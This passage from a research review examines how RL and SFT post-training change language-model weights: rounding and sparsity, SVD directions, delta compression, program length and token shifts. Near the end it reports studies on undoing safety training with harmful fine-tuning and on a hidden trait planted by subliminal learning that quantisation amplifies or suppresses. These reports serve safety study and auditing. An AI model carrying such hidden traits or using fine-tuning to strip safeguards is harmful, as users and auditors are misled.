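The unchanged share of weights falls steadily as the distance grows, whatever the training method. JustRL is the most useful case because RL moved its weights almost as far as SFT moved those of R1-Qwen, and left only slightly more of them unchanged. Both columns are computed from the same stored weights, so some connection is inevitable. Still, once the distance is known, knowing whether a step was RL or SFT adds little to a prediction of the unchanged share.

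### The same weights in different runs

Rounding may explain why few weights change, but it less easily explains why different runs change many of the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If each run had changed weights at random, 36.7% of the weights changed in one run would also have changed in the other, but about 60% did. A harder test compared runs with different seeds, data and algorithms. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59% also changed under PRIME, compared with 23% expected by chance.

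Zhu and colleagues compared five RL-trained models that shared a starting checkpoint but used different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, the average ratio ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across weight matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

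They argue that limited precision alone cannot produce this pattern. Their training software kept the optimiser's records and the accumulated gradients in float32, so the small updates were not simply lost during training. In their account, the pretrained model's structure steers RL towards particular weights, and rounding then removes the smaller updates elsewhere, which makes the preference look like sparsity.

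The argument rules out only rounding that affects all positions equally, but the effect of rounding depends on a weight's size. A small weight needs only a small update to change its stored value, and runs that share a starting model begin with the same small weights. Those weights would therefore tend to change in every run, even if training updates were equally large everywhere. The chance figures above don't account for this because they treat every weight as equally likely to change.

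Data from Yu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much weight size increases the overlap between runs. They compared DeepScaleR's RL with an on-policy distillation run from the same starting model. The smallest tenth of the weights contained about 30% of the weights that RL changed and 37% of those that distillation changed. If the runs were otherwise independent, both within the smallest tenth and within the remaining weights, distillation would also have changed about 27% of the weights that RL changed, compared with 17% if size played no role.

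The actual overlap was 52%. Dividing the weights into more size groups would raise the expected overlap further, though perhaps not to 52%. This pair of runs may also overlap more than most because DeepScaleR was the teacher in the distillation run. A better test would compare runs with different goals and calculate the overlap expected by chance separately for weights of similar size.

### What an unchanged weight means

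A released model runs on its stored weights, so an update that rounding has removed cannot affect its answers. In that sense, many RL-trained models share most of their weights with the model they started from. But the float32 copy used in training may differ from the starting model almost everywhere, and saving the same model in another format would give a different count of unchanged weights.

The evidence indicates that RL, as developers usually run it, makes small changes to nearly all the weights rather than training a small subnetwork and leaving the rest unchanged. Across runs, the changes large enough to survive rounding fall in the same places more often than chance alone would predict. The sizes of the starting weights probably explain some of this overlap.

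## Which directions in weight space do the updates take?

Two updates can have the same length and change the same number of weights but affect a model differently. Researchers usually compare their directions by splitting each weight matrix into parts with singular value decomposition (SVD) and checking which parts each update changes.

### A matrix as a set of routes

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of terms. Each term takes the amount of one pattern in the input, multiplies it by a strength (the singular value), and adds that much of one pattern to the output. The decomposition is written W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns, and the diagonal of Σ holds the strengths. The input patterns are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output patterns.

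The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −1). Its first route therefore has strength 3 and its second has strength 1. Training could strengthen the first route, or it could send part of the input pattern (1, 1) to the output pattern (1, −1).

| Matrix | First row | Second row | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 and 1 |
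| First route strengthened | 2.15, 1.15 | 1.15, 2.15 | 3.3 and 1 |
| First input partly redirected | 2.15, 1.15 | 0.85, 1.85 | 3.02 and 0.99 |

Both changes alter every entry by 0.15, so they have the same norm. The redirected matrix turns (1, 1) into (3.3, 2.7), but its strengths have hardly changed.

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 4,096 singular values but almost 16.8 million possible cross-connections between its singular directions. If a small update pointed in a random direction, only about 1/64 of its length would go into changing the singular values. Almost any small update will leave them nearly as they were, so stable singular values alone are weak evidence of how someone trained the model.

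### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues argue that RLVR avoids a model's strongest routes, and they explain this with three "gates" that each update passes through.

The first gate limits the size of a step. On-policy training reweights answers that the model already gives, so one step changes the output probabilities only slightly. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to a change in each direction. If the KL is at most K and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, the step's length is at most √(2K/μ).

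The second gate affects the direction of an update, because the same KL limit allows a larger step in directions that affect the outputs less. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a model with a few very sensitive directions, which are largely the ones its weight matrices amplify most, and that RL moves the weights along less sensitive ones instead. The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

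The theorems support only part of this account. They show that no singular value can change by more than the update's largest singular value, and that the strongest routes cannot turn far if the update is small compared with the gaps between strengths. Both results hold for any small update, including one from SFT, so they do not show that RL has a preferred direction. The KL limit applies only to a single step, and a training run may have thousands.

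Zhu and colleagues measured how far the top singular directions of the weight matrices rotated and how much the singular values changed. Both changes were small after RLVR and much larger after SFT. They were also small in models trained with RL to act as agents and in chat models trained with preference optimisation. But these comparisons did not control for update size. In Klear-Reasoner, one of the main examples, SFT had moved the weights about 145 times as far as RL did.

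They also looked at "principal weights", the entries that are largest when a matrix is rebuilt from only its top singular components. RL visibly changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights that were initially small. Rounding would produce much the same pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and rounding hides small changes to large weights.

A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives somewhat better support. The model moved away from its starting policy more slowly when RL could update only the principal half of the weights than under any other restriction they tried. When they froze only the weights that were both principal and fairly large, and trained the remaining 70% or so, the run closely followed ordinary training. Rounding may contribute to these results too.

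### Rotating the weights

Zhu and colleagues then tried to disrupt the pattern without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, the value matrix produces vectors in a set of internal coordinates, and the output matrix takes those vectors as input. Rotating the coordinates in the value matrix and making the matching rotation in the output matrix leaves the layer's output exactly the same, because the two rotations cancel.

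They applied the rotation to one layer of Qwen3-4B-Base. In another layer, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. After RL, they compared which weights had changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They took this as causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry determines where RL makes its changes.

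The result shows that where the weights change depends on how they are laid out as well as on what the network computes. It does not show that the directions with large singular values determine where the changes occur, because the rotation leaves every singular value the same. The rotation also moves the small weights, which would move the changes that survive rounding. Reordering the heads would shift the changed positions even if training changed each head exactly as it would have in the original order.

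### What happens without the strength changes?

Qi and colleagues tested which part of an update improves the model. They expressed each update in terms of the base matrix's own routes, P = U₀ᵀ(ΔW)V₀, and split it into three parts:

- The diagonal of P changes the strengths of existing routes.
- The other entries of P remix the routes, connecting an existing input pattern to a different output pattern.
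- The out-of-frame part is whatever P cannot express. For example, a matrix with three inputs and two outputs has at most two routes, so it ignores at least one input direction, and training can make it start reading from there. Square matrices have no such part.

The three parts are at right angles to each other, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole update. Strength changes made up at most 1.1% of this total in nine of the 11 SFT steps and all 17 RL steps tested. The shapes of the matrices mostly determined how the rest was split between remixing and the out-of-frame part. In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and DeepSeekMath, remixing made up about 74% and the out-of-frame part about 26%, in both SFT and RL.

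For the removal test, Qi and colleagues removed the strength part from each update, added the rest to the starting model, and measured the average score on five mathematics benchmarks. The full update had improved the score by at least one point in 25 of the steps. In 24 of those steps, the model without the strength part scored within 4.3 points of the model with the full update.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reproduce the reasoning of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. It lost 20.3 points and scored below its base model. Its answers also became repetitive, with the word "Wait" appearing about 172 times per answer instead of 46.

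In most of the other models the strength part was so small that removing it could hardly have mattered. Qi and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed a random part of the update of equal size. Only two models had a strength part large enough for a clear comparison:

| SFT model | Strength share of squared length | Points lost without strength part | Points lost without random part |
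|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner | 14.9% | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.4% | 20.3 | 5.0 |

The strength changes mattered less than a random part of the update for Klear-Reasoner, but much more than a random part for the distilled model. The count of 24 out of 25 shows that strength changes are usually unnecessary, but it is weak evidence that large ones are unimportant.

The remixing and out-of-frame parts of an update can also depend on each other. Klear-Reasoner's SFT raised the score from 21.2 to 60.4. Applying either part alone gave a score below 10, while applying both gave 56.1. After RL, either part alone usually recovered much of the gain.

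### Does reinforcement learning have its own geometry?

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the three-gate paper with the same lead author, compared strength changes with those expected from a random update. A score of 1 matches chance. A long RLVR run scored between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, and the SFT step before it scored between 89 and 1,364.

The RLVR figure weakens the case for the second gate. If RL actively avoided changing the singular values, the figure should be well below 1. Zhu, Cong and colleagues acknowledge that they found no strong suppression of these changes. RL preserves the singular values about as well as a random update of the same size would.

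The SFT figure is far from chance, but it comes from a single training step, the one that produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was the exception in the removal test. In five of the 11 SFT steps that Qi and colleagues measured, the strength share rounds to 0.0%. MiMo's SFT and subsequent RL each had a share of 0.5%. Large strength changes therefore occur in some heavy SFT runs rather than in SFT generally.

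The size of the update does not fully explain them either. SFT moved OLMo 3's weights further than the distilled model's, yet only 0.3% of OLMo 3's update went into strengths. One possible cause is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step. Shrinking the distilled model's weights by about 9% in total would account for its strength share.

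*ISO*'s stronger result is that RL can evidently teach a model to reason better by changing only what its routes connect. The model kept most of its gains when its original strengths were restored after RL. With all its strengths fixed during RL, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.0 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8 for the best ordinary run with the same type of optimiser. In a smaller model, letting the strengths change as well made almost no difference.

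Qi and colleagues disagree that SFT and RL updates are geometrically distinct, and conclude that data and compute matter more than the algorithm. Their main evidence is the UniReason pair, whose updates point in nearly the same direction, probably because the analysis used the wrong reference checkpoint. Their other pairs of updates from a shared starting model were only weakly aligned, whether both came from RL, both from SFT or one from each. The algorithm does not predict how closely two updates align, but none of these pairs tests the effect of data and compute in a controlled way.

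When RL followed SFT, the remixing parts of the two updates were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.008 in magnitude, so RL did little to continue or undo the earlier change. Nine of the 12 later steps still deviated from perpendicular by more than chance would explain, with six pointing very slightly against the SFT update and three very slightly along it.

### Uniform scaling and shared rotation

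He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, propose a single formula for post-training:

W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α multiplies all the main strengths by nearly the same factor, and Q applies the same rotation to the input and output patterns. Instruction-tuned models and distilled reasoning models both showed this pattern, and it was also reported after RL. In reasoning models, the attention output matrices had a higher scaling factor than the other matrices.

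The scaling was tested by replacing each trained model's strengths with the base model's, multiplied by a constant. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 85.1% to 85.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score rose from 62.9% to 69.5%, although a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have favoured the modified version if it wrote shorter answers. Using strengths from a differently pretrained model reduced both scores to zero.

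The 20.3-point loss that Qi and colleagues found in the same distilled model does not necessarily contradict this result, because He and Cao kept a uniform scaling factor, whereas removing the diagonal of P removes the scaling. He and Cao show that scaling the strengths acts like a change of temperature, making attention more or less concentrated, which could affect whether a model settles on an answer. The diagonal also reflects some of the effect of rotation. Turning both routes in the 2 by 2 example by 20 degrees would lower the first diagonal entry from 3 to about 2.77, even with the strengths unchanged.

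The shared rotation may be less surprising than it looks, because a small random update should also produce it. If two routes have equal strength, rotating their input and output patterns together by any angle leaves the matrix unchanged. Real weight matrices have many routes of nearly equal strength, so a tiny change to the matrix can rotate these patterns a long way, and by almost the same amount on both sides. He and Cao compared their models with a separately pretrained one, which does not test whether a random update would have the same effect.

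They also returned the output patterns in the attention layers to their base positions while leaving the input patterns rotated. Accuracy fell to zero, and applying the input rotation to the output patterns largely restored it. The input and output rotations clearly have to match, but a mismatch would damage any matrix, so the test does not show that the rotation contains what post-training taught the model.

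### Six training methods on the same answers

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training objective. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with each of six objectives on the same answers. A larger model had written four answers to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, on the attention matrices only. They later added on-policy RL for comparison.

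| Method | How it uses answers | Cosine with SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Trains only on correct answers | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights answers by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Scores fixed answers against their group's average | 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by its current probability | 0.57 |
| DPO | Compares better and worse answers | 0.06 |
| On-policy GRPO | Scores the model's own new answers | 0.03 |

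GRPO, a common RL algorithm, produced an update much like SFT's when applied to fixed answers, but one almost perpendicular to SFT's when applied to the model's own answers. This gives both sides of the dispute some support. On-policy RL did take a different direction, but the source of the answers seems to have mattered more than the formula for scoring them.

The random starting point also had a large effect. With the same seed, SFT and RFT updates were nearly parallel, but two SFT runs with different seeds had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.36. LoRA begins with random input directions, which differed between seeds, but the main output directions still agreed closely. Changing the learning rate tenfold also changed the update's direction, giving a cosine of about 0.55. DPO used far fewer examples than SFT and a learning rate ten times lower, so its objective may not be the only reason its update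 differs from the others.

The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained and scored 94.0% on grade-school math problems. SFT reduced this to 87.6%, while DPO and on-policy GRPO left it almost unchanged, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The direction of the SFT update therefore partly reflects a loss of ability, and the experiment cannot show which direction leads to better reasoning.

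### Safety has no separate set of directions

Some proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model's weights in its own distinct directions, so that keeping later fine-tuning out of those directions would preserve the model's safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the strongest directions of the difference. They did the same for versions they had trained only on safe answers.

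They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update in those strongest directions. These directions contained no more of the harmful updates than of the useful ones, and no more of either than random directions did. But changes along them had stronger effects than changes along random directions, making mathematics training more useful and harmful training more harmful.

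Removing these directions did not separate the two effects either. Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the directions from the update. This reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability faster than removing random ones. In a direct comparison of useful, harmful and safety updates, the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair.

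These tests cover only linear subspaces, so safety could still depend on finer or nonlinear structure. But they don't support the idea that one can split a weight difference into a safety part and a capability part and measure the length of each.

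## How far can the weight difference be compressed?

A company that serves many versions of one model can store one copy of the base and a compressed weight difference for each version. The size of the compressed file is also evidence of how much information post-training added. If the base combined with a small file behaves like the post-trained model, then post-training added no more information than the file contains, at least for the behaviours tested.

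Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *BitDelta* that the weight difference should compress well because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and so should add less new information. The size of the compressed file sets an upper limit on how much information post-training added, so a large file may just mean that the compression method is poor.

### One bit per weight

BitDelta treats each large weight matrix separately:

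1. Keep only the sign of each entry in the weight difference, plus or minus, which takes one bit.
2. Multiply all the signs by a single number, the scale, which starts as the average absolute size of the entries.
3. Adjust the scales, leaving the signs fixed, until the compressed model's raw next-token scores match the fine-tuned model's as closely as possible on a small sample of web text.

Suppose four entries of the difference are +0.003, −0.001, +0.002 and −0.002. Their average size is 0.002, so the compressed version is +0.002, −0.002, +0.002 and −0.002. It keeps the direction each weight moved but not how far.

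If the entries of the weight difference follow a bell curve, this compression leaves an error vector about 60% as long as the difference itself. The compressed models still scored close to the originals on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school math) and MT-Bench (conversation, marked out of 10).

| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 39.0 | 13.6 | – |
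| Llama 2 7B, chat | 45.3 | 22.7 | 6.56 |
| One-bit, starting scales | 41.1 | 18.3 | 6.31 |
| One-bit, fitted scales | 45.0 | 20.2 | 6.47 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 44.8 | 52.7 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 52.8 | 47.6 | 7.12 |
| One-bit, starting scales | 41.6 | 42.4 | 6.85 |
| One-bit, fitted scales | 51.4 | 48.8 | 7.06 |

Fitting one number per matrix made a large difference. Without it, the compressed 70B model did worse on TruthfulQA than the base. The GSM8K scores at 70B are little evidence of what the compression kept, because the base already did better than the chat model. Liu, Xiao and colleagues make a similar point about several other tests, where a compressed model can do well simply because its base does.

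They also tried keeping only the 128 strongest directions of each matrix's difference, which takes about the same memory. The 7B model then scored at most 17.8 on GSM8K and 5.85 on MT-Bench. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions, so keeping only a few loses more than storing every entry less precisely.

At one bit per weight, the difference for a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 0.9 GB, compared with 14 GB for the full weights at 16 bits. BitDelta's file for Llama 2 7B was larger, at 1.24 GB, because BitDelta leaves the embedding and output layers uncompressed. Its file for the 70B model was 8.95 GB. These are large savings for a server, but 0.9 GB could still hold a great deal of information.

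### Heavily trained models compress less well

Several later methods refine this idea. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) gives more bits to some singular directions of the difference than to others. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) keeps one sign per weight but fits a scale for each row or column, on the premise that fine-tuned weights are rarely far from the base weights.

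That premise holds less well for recent models. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million math examples. The average change per weight grew from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods did worse as it grew. A one-bit version of an update loses roughly the same proportion of it whatever its size, so larger updates leave larger errors, which disturb the network more.

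On five heavily trained models, BitDelta lost 56% of the improvement over the base. In a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it cut the score on the MATH problem set from 92.3 to 21.0, below the base model's 64.2. BitDelta's scores exactly match those of plain one-bit rounding, so Li and colleagues may have skipped fitting its scales, which would make the comparison unfair to BitDelta.

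Their own method stores the signs, then adds a low-rank correction for the remaining error. At two bits per weight, it kept about 94% of the improvement on the same five models. Losses were larger on harder tests. For a distilled Llama model, the method kept 88% of the gain on MATH but only 54% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. Whether a difference appears to compress "without loss" therefore depends on how hard the tests are.

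### Training only a few numbers

Compressing a finished update shows how much of it one can discard, but not how small it could have been if training had been limited to small updates from the start. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal size on one math dataset. Full fine-tuning scored 88.9 on GSM8K, the best low-rank approximation of its update scored 69.8, and a low-rank update trained directly with LoRA scored 74.4.

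LoRA adds a product BA to each weight matrix, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that rank-1 LoRA did as well as full training when Llama 3.1 8B learned mathematics through RL. In SFT, low-rank additions kept up with full training at first but fell behind once the dataset exceeded what they could store.

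Thinking Machines, an AI company, had expected this based on how much information each training method provides. In SFT, the model can learn from every token of an example. In the usual forms of RL, it learns about the task only from the score, which provides at most one bit per attempt if the score is simply right or wrong.

The experiment on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At most one bit per attempt gives a maximum of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, which by the same count provided less than 0.7 megabytes. Storing the weight difference for that 671-billion-parameter model at one bit per parameter would take about 84 gigabytes, over 100,000 times as much.

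The argument limits how much the model can learn about what earns a reward, but not how much its behaviour changes, since a single bit is enough to select between two very different ways of acting. It also does not cover training that gives feedback on every token, such as on-policy distillation.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compressed the difference much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and recombines them using fixed random patterns. Training sets only the strength of each pattern, and many matrices can share the same strengths. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and SFT only 84%.

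Part of the 15-point gain may have little to do with reasoning. In a second set-up, which used a different prompt template and training data, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 numbers raised that to 91.8%. The low starting score in the first set-up may partly reflect an unfamiliar answer format. Harder tests in the second set-up leave more room for improvement, as these averages over six math tests show:

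| Numbers trained with RL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training thirteen numbers (26 bytes) gave the Instruct model about two-thirds of the gain from full training. But Alibaba had already post-trained that model, so the 26 bytes don't include the earlier changes from the base model. The math model, apparently a base model, got less than a third of the full gain from 196 numbers.

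*Tina* (2025) has the same limitation. It applied LoRA and RL to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to reason with SFT, and the best *Tina* model improved on that model by more than 20%.

Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

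Training only a few numbers can still move the weights a long way. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can alter almost every entry of every matrix they control, and the method does not fix how far those entries move. The number of trained values measures how much information is needed to describe the change.

### The shortest program that does the task

One-bit weight differences, small adapters and well-chosen prompts all suggest that adapting a model takes little information, but they are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

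A task, in their definition, consists of a set of inputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of task T at performance δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with access to it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a cut-off for "short", so they report the trade-off between program length and performance instead of setting one.

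No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they built short ones in three ways:

- The program contains a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes instructions, and leaves the model's weights alone.
- The program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- The program contains the weights of a trained adapter, such as LoRA.

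The model helps compress the text. A token to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half takes one bit and a near-certain one takes almost none. The count includes the Python script and everything stored with it, but not standard software libraries.

Fine-tuning data can take much less space to store than the weight difference it produces. LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples contain about 750,000 tokens. At one bit per token, which Thinking Machines gives as a typical figure, they would fit in about 94 kilobytes. A weight difference stored at one bit per parameter would take about 8 GB for LIMA's 65-billion-parameter model, but anyone with the base model, the examples and the training code could recreate the same update.

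BitDelta would overstate the information fine-tuning adds by a factor of about 100, based on figures from Vergara-Browne and colleagues. One bit per weight comes to 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, their smallest model, while their largest dataset takes 30 million bits. They nevertheless write that BitDelta's results "understate" the information.

They tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase". Before adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score to 72.2%. Most of that program was probably ordinary code, since the scripts for prompting and for training on examples alone take 2,832 to 3,704 bits.

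A 151-kilobyte program raised the same model to 78.4%, only six points more than the 545-byte program, though it was nearly 280 times as long. Even much longer programs did not improve substantially on this score. In general, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

### Post-training makes the program shorter

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared the program lengths each model needed before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, the best scores were higher, and lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. This suggests that much of what post-training did was make abilities accessible with programs hundreds or thousands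 of times shorter.

The most extreme figure is for the pretrained SmolLM3, which reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 GB. That is the size of the whole 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight, so the program apparently stored a complete fine-tuned copy. A program of about 4 MB that stored the training data and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same model, so the pretrained models may need megabytes rather than gigabytes.

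The comparison also includes mid-training, because the pretrained checkpoints come from before that stage, so part of the improvement may be due to it. Post-training for both model families also included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. A model already trained on a task needs less information from the short program, because that information is now in its weights.

All these lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. Each length also applies only to the task on which the program was scored. A 151-kilobyte program that solves grade-school math problems might not reproduce a chat model's refusals, tone or handling of medical questions. A program that matched the post-trained model in every situation could be far longer, and nobody has measured its length.

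### What the usual tests miss

Compression can remove much of what fine-tuning taught while leaving general test scores intact. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied quantisation, the common practice of rounding a whole fine-tuned model to fewer bits. As with bfloat16, the rounding can return a slightly changed weight to its value before fine-tuning.

In one experiment, fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 to converse in a distinctive style raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 on a scale of 0 to 2. Ordinary rounding to the 8-bit format FP8 reduced the score to 1.081, and choosing the rounding scales to minimise error reduced it to as low as 0.260, close to the base model's score. The general score meanwhile rose from 1.438 to 1.571. Choosing scales that preserve the direction of the weight difference restored the style score to as high as 1.761.

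DeepSeek originally released the base weights in FP8, which may have made rounding especially likely to return weights to their old values. Still, anyone who checked only the general score would have concluded that the compression had done no harm.

*Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (Liu, Sun et al., 2024) reports a similar effect on safety. The researchers fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then applied BitDelta to the difference between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model. A language model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Llama 2 7B's average rose from 1.10 to 3.34 after the harmful training and fell back to 1.13 after compression. For Mistral 7B, compression lowered the average only from 4.68 to 4.20, well above the original 2.87. Quantising the whole fine-tuned Llama model instead of the difference left the harmful behaviour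 almost unchanged.

Compression kept almost none of the increase in harmfulness but more than half of the gain in accuracy on a trivia test. The same kind of harmful training had raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the test from 48.2% to 56.0%, and the compressed model still scored 53.0%.

Compression made these models safer because the reference was a chat model that already refused harmful requests. If the reference were a base model and the difference contained the safety training, compression could weaken the refusals instead. Liu, Sun and colleagues did not test that case.

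Even a compressed model that keeps nearly all of the weight difference can behave differently from the uncompressed model. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for pandas by fine-tuning it on number sequences written by a copy of the model that favoured them. Researchers call this subliminal learning because the trait never appears in the training data. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned model gave "panda" an average probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

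Two standard methods of quantising the model to 4 bits both kept over 99% of the weight difference along its original direction. One method raised the panda probability to about 64% and the other cut it to about 29%, although their rounding errors were almost equal in size. Shuffling one method's errors among nearby weights, without changing their sizes, left the preference at between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original strength.

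When Masud and Shefa taught a preference openly, with text about pandas, it stayed between 50% and 53% under both methods. This fragility may therefore be specific to traits that a model picks up indirectly. Developers are also least likely to test for these traits, and testing the 16-bit model would not have predicted how strongly either 4-bit version expressed the indirectly learned trait.

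## How often do the base and post-trained models choose different words?

Several research teams have checked whether base and post-trained models would choose the same next token after the same text. The models usually would, and after RL they often disagree at only a few percent of positions. Those positions account for most of the improvement from RL in mathematics.

### Looking up each word in the base model's list

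Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a simple method:

1. The post-trained model answers a question, always choosing the token to which it gives the highest probability.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks every token that could come next.
3. The researchers look up where the post-trained model's chosen token falls in the base model's ranking.

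A position is unshifted if the post-trained model's token was also the base model's first choice, marginal if it was the second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal.

The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. For example, in one answer about dogs, the base model's first choices included the breed name "Chihuahua" and details of the breed's size. The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Two chat models trained with SFT alone showed a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues took the results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

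The 77.7% figure overstates how similar the two models are, because the base model chose each token after seeing the chat model's text up to that point. Writing on its own, the base model would soon have produced different text. If 22.3% of choices differ and the differences are spread evenly, the first one comes at about the fourth or fifth token. The figure also counts many tokens that are easy to predict from grammar or spelling, such as the second half of a long word, and any two competent models would agree on those.

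Ranks also don't show how confident a model is. In the earlier example, post-training raised the probability of "Yes" from 0.50 to 0.90, but the position counts as unshifted because "Yes" was the first choice both times.

### SFT changes more choices than RL

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on models they had trained to reason, some with SFT and some with the RL algorithm GRPO.

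| Training | Base's first choice | Second or third choice | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat (SFT and RL) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT, 2026 | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| RL, 2026 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

SFT moved more than 20 times as many tokens out of the top three as RL did. Many of the words SFT shifted came from the phrasing of the training problems, such as "requested" and "allowed", while RL more often shifted words about calculation, such as "count" and "sum". Although RL shifted fewer tokens, it raised Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics tests more, from 64.2 to 69.0, compared with 65.0 for SFT.

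Both runs processed roughly 190,000 answers, but SFT used a learning rate five times higher, which probably explains some of the gap. The starting models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, had apparently already gone through post-training, so the close match between the SFT row and the Llama 2 row is probably a coincidence.

Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed token ranks much less than SFT did in their UniReason models. After RL, a token's rank differed from its rank in the base model by 0.98 places on average. In one of the RL model's answers, only 14 tokens had a different rank in the base model.

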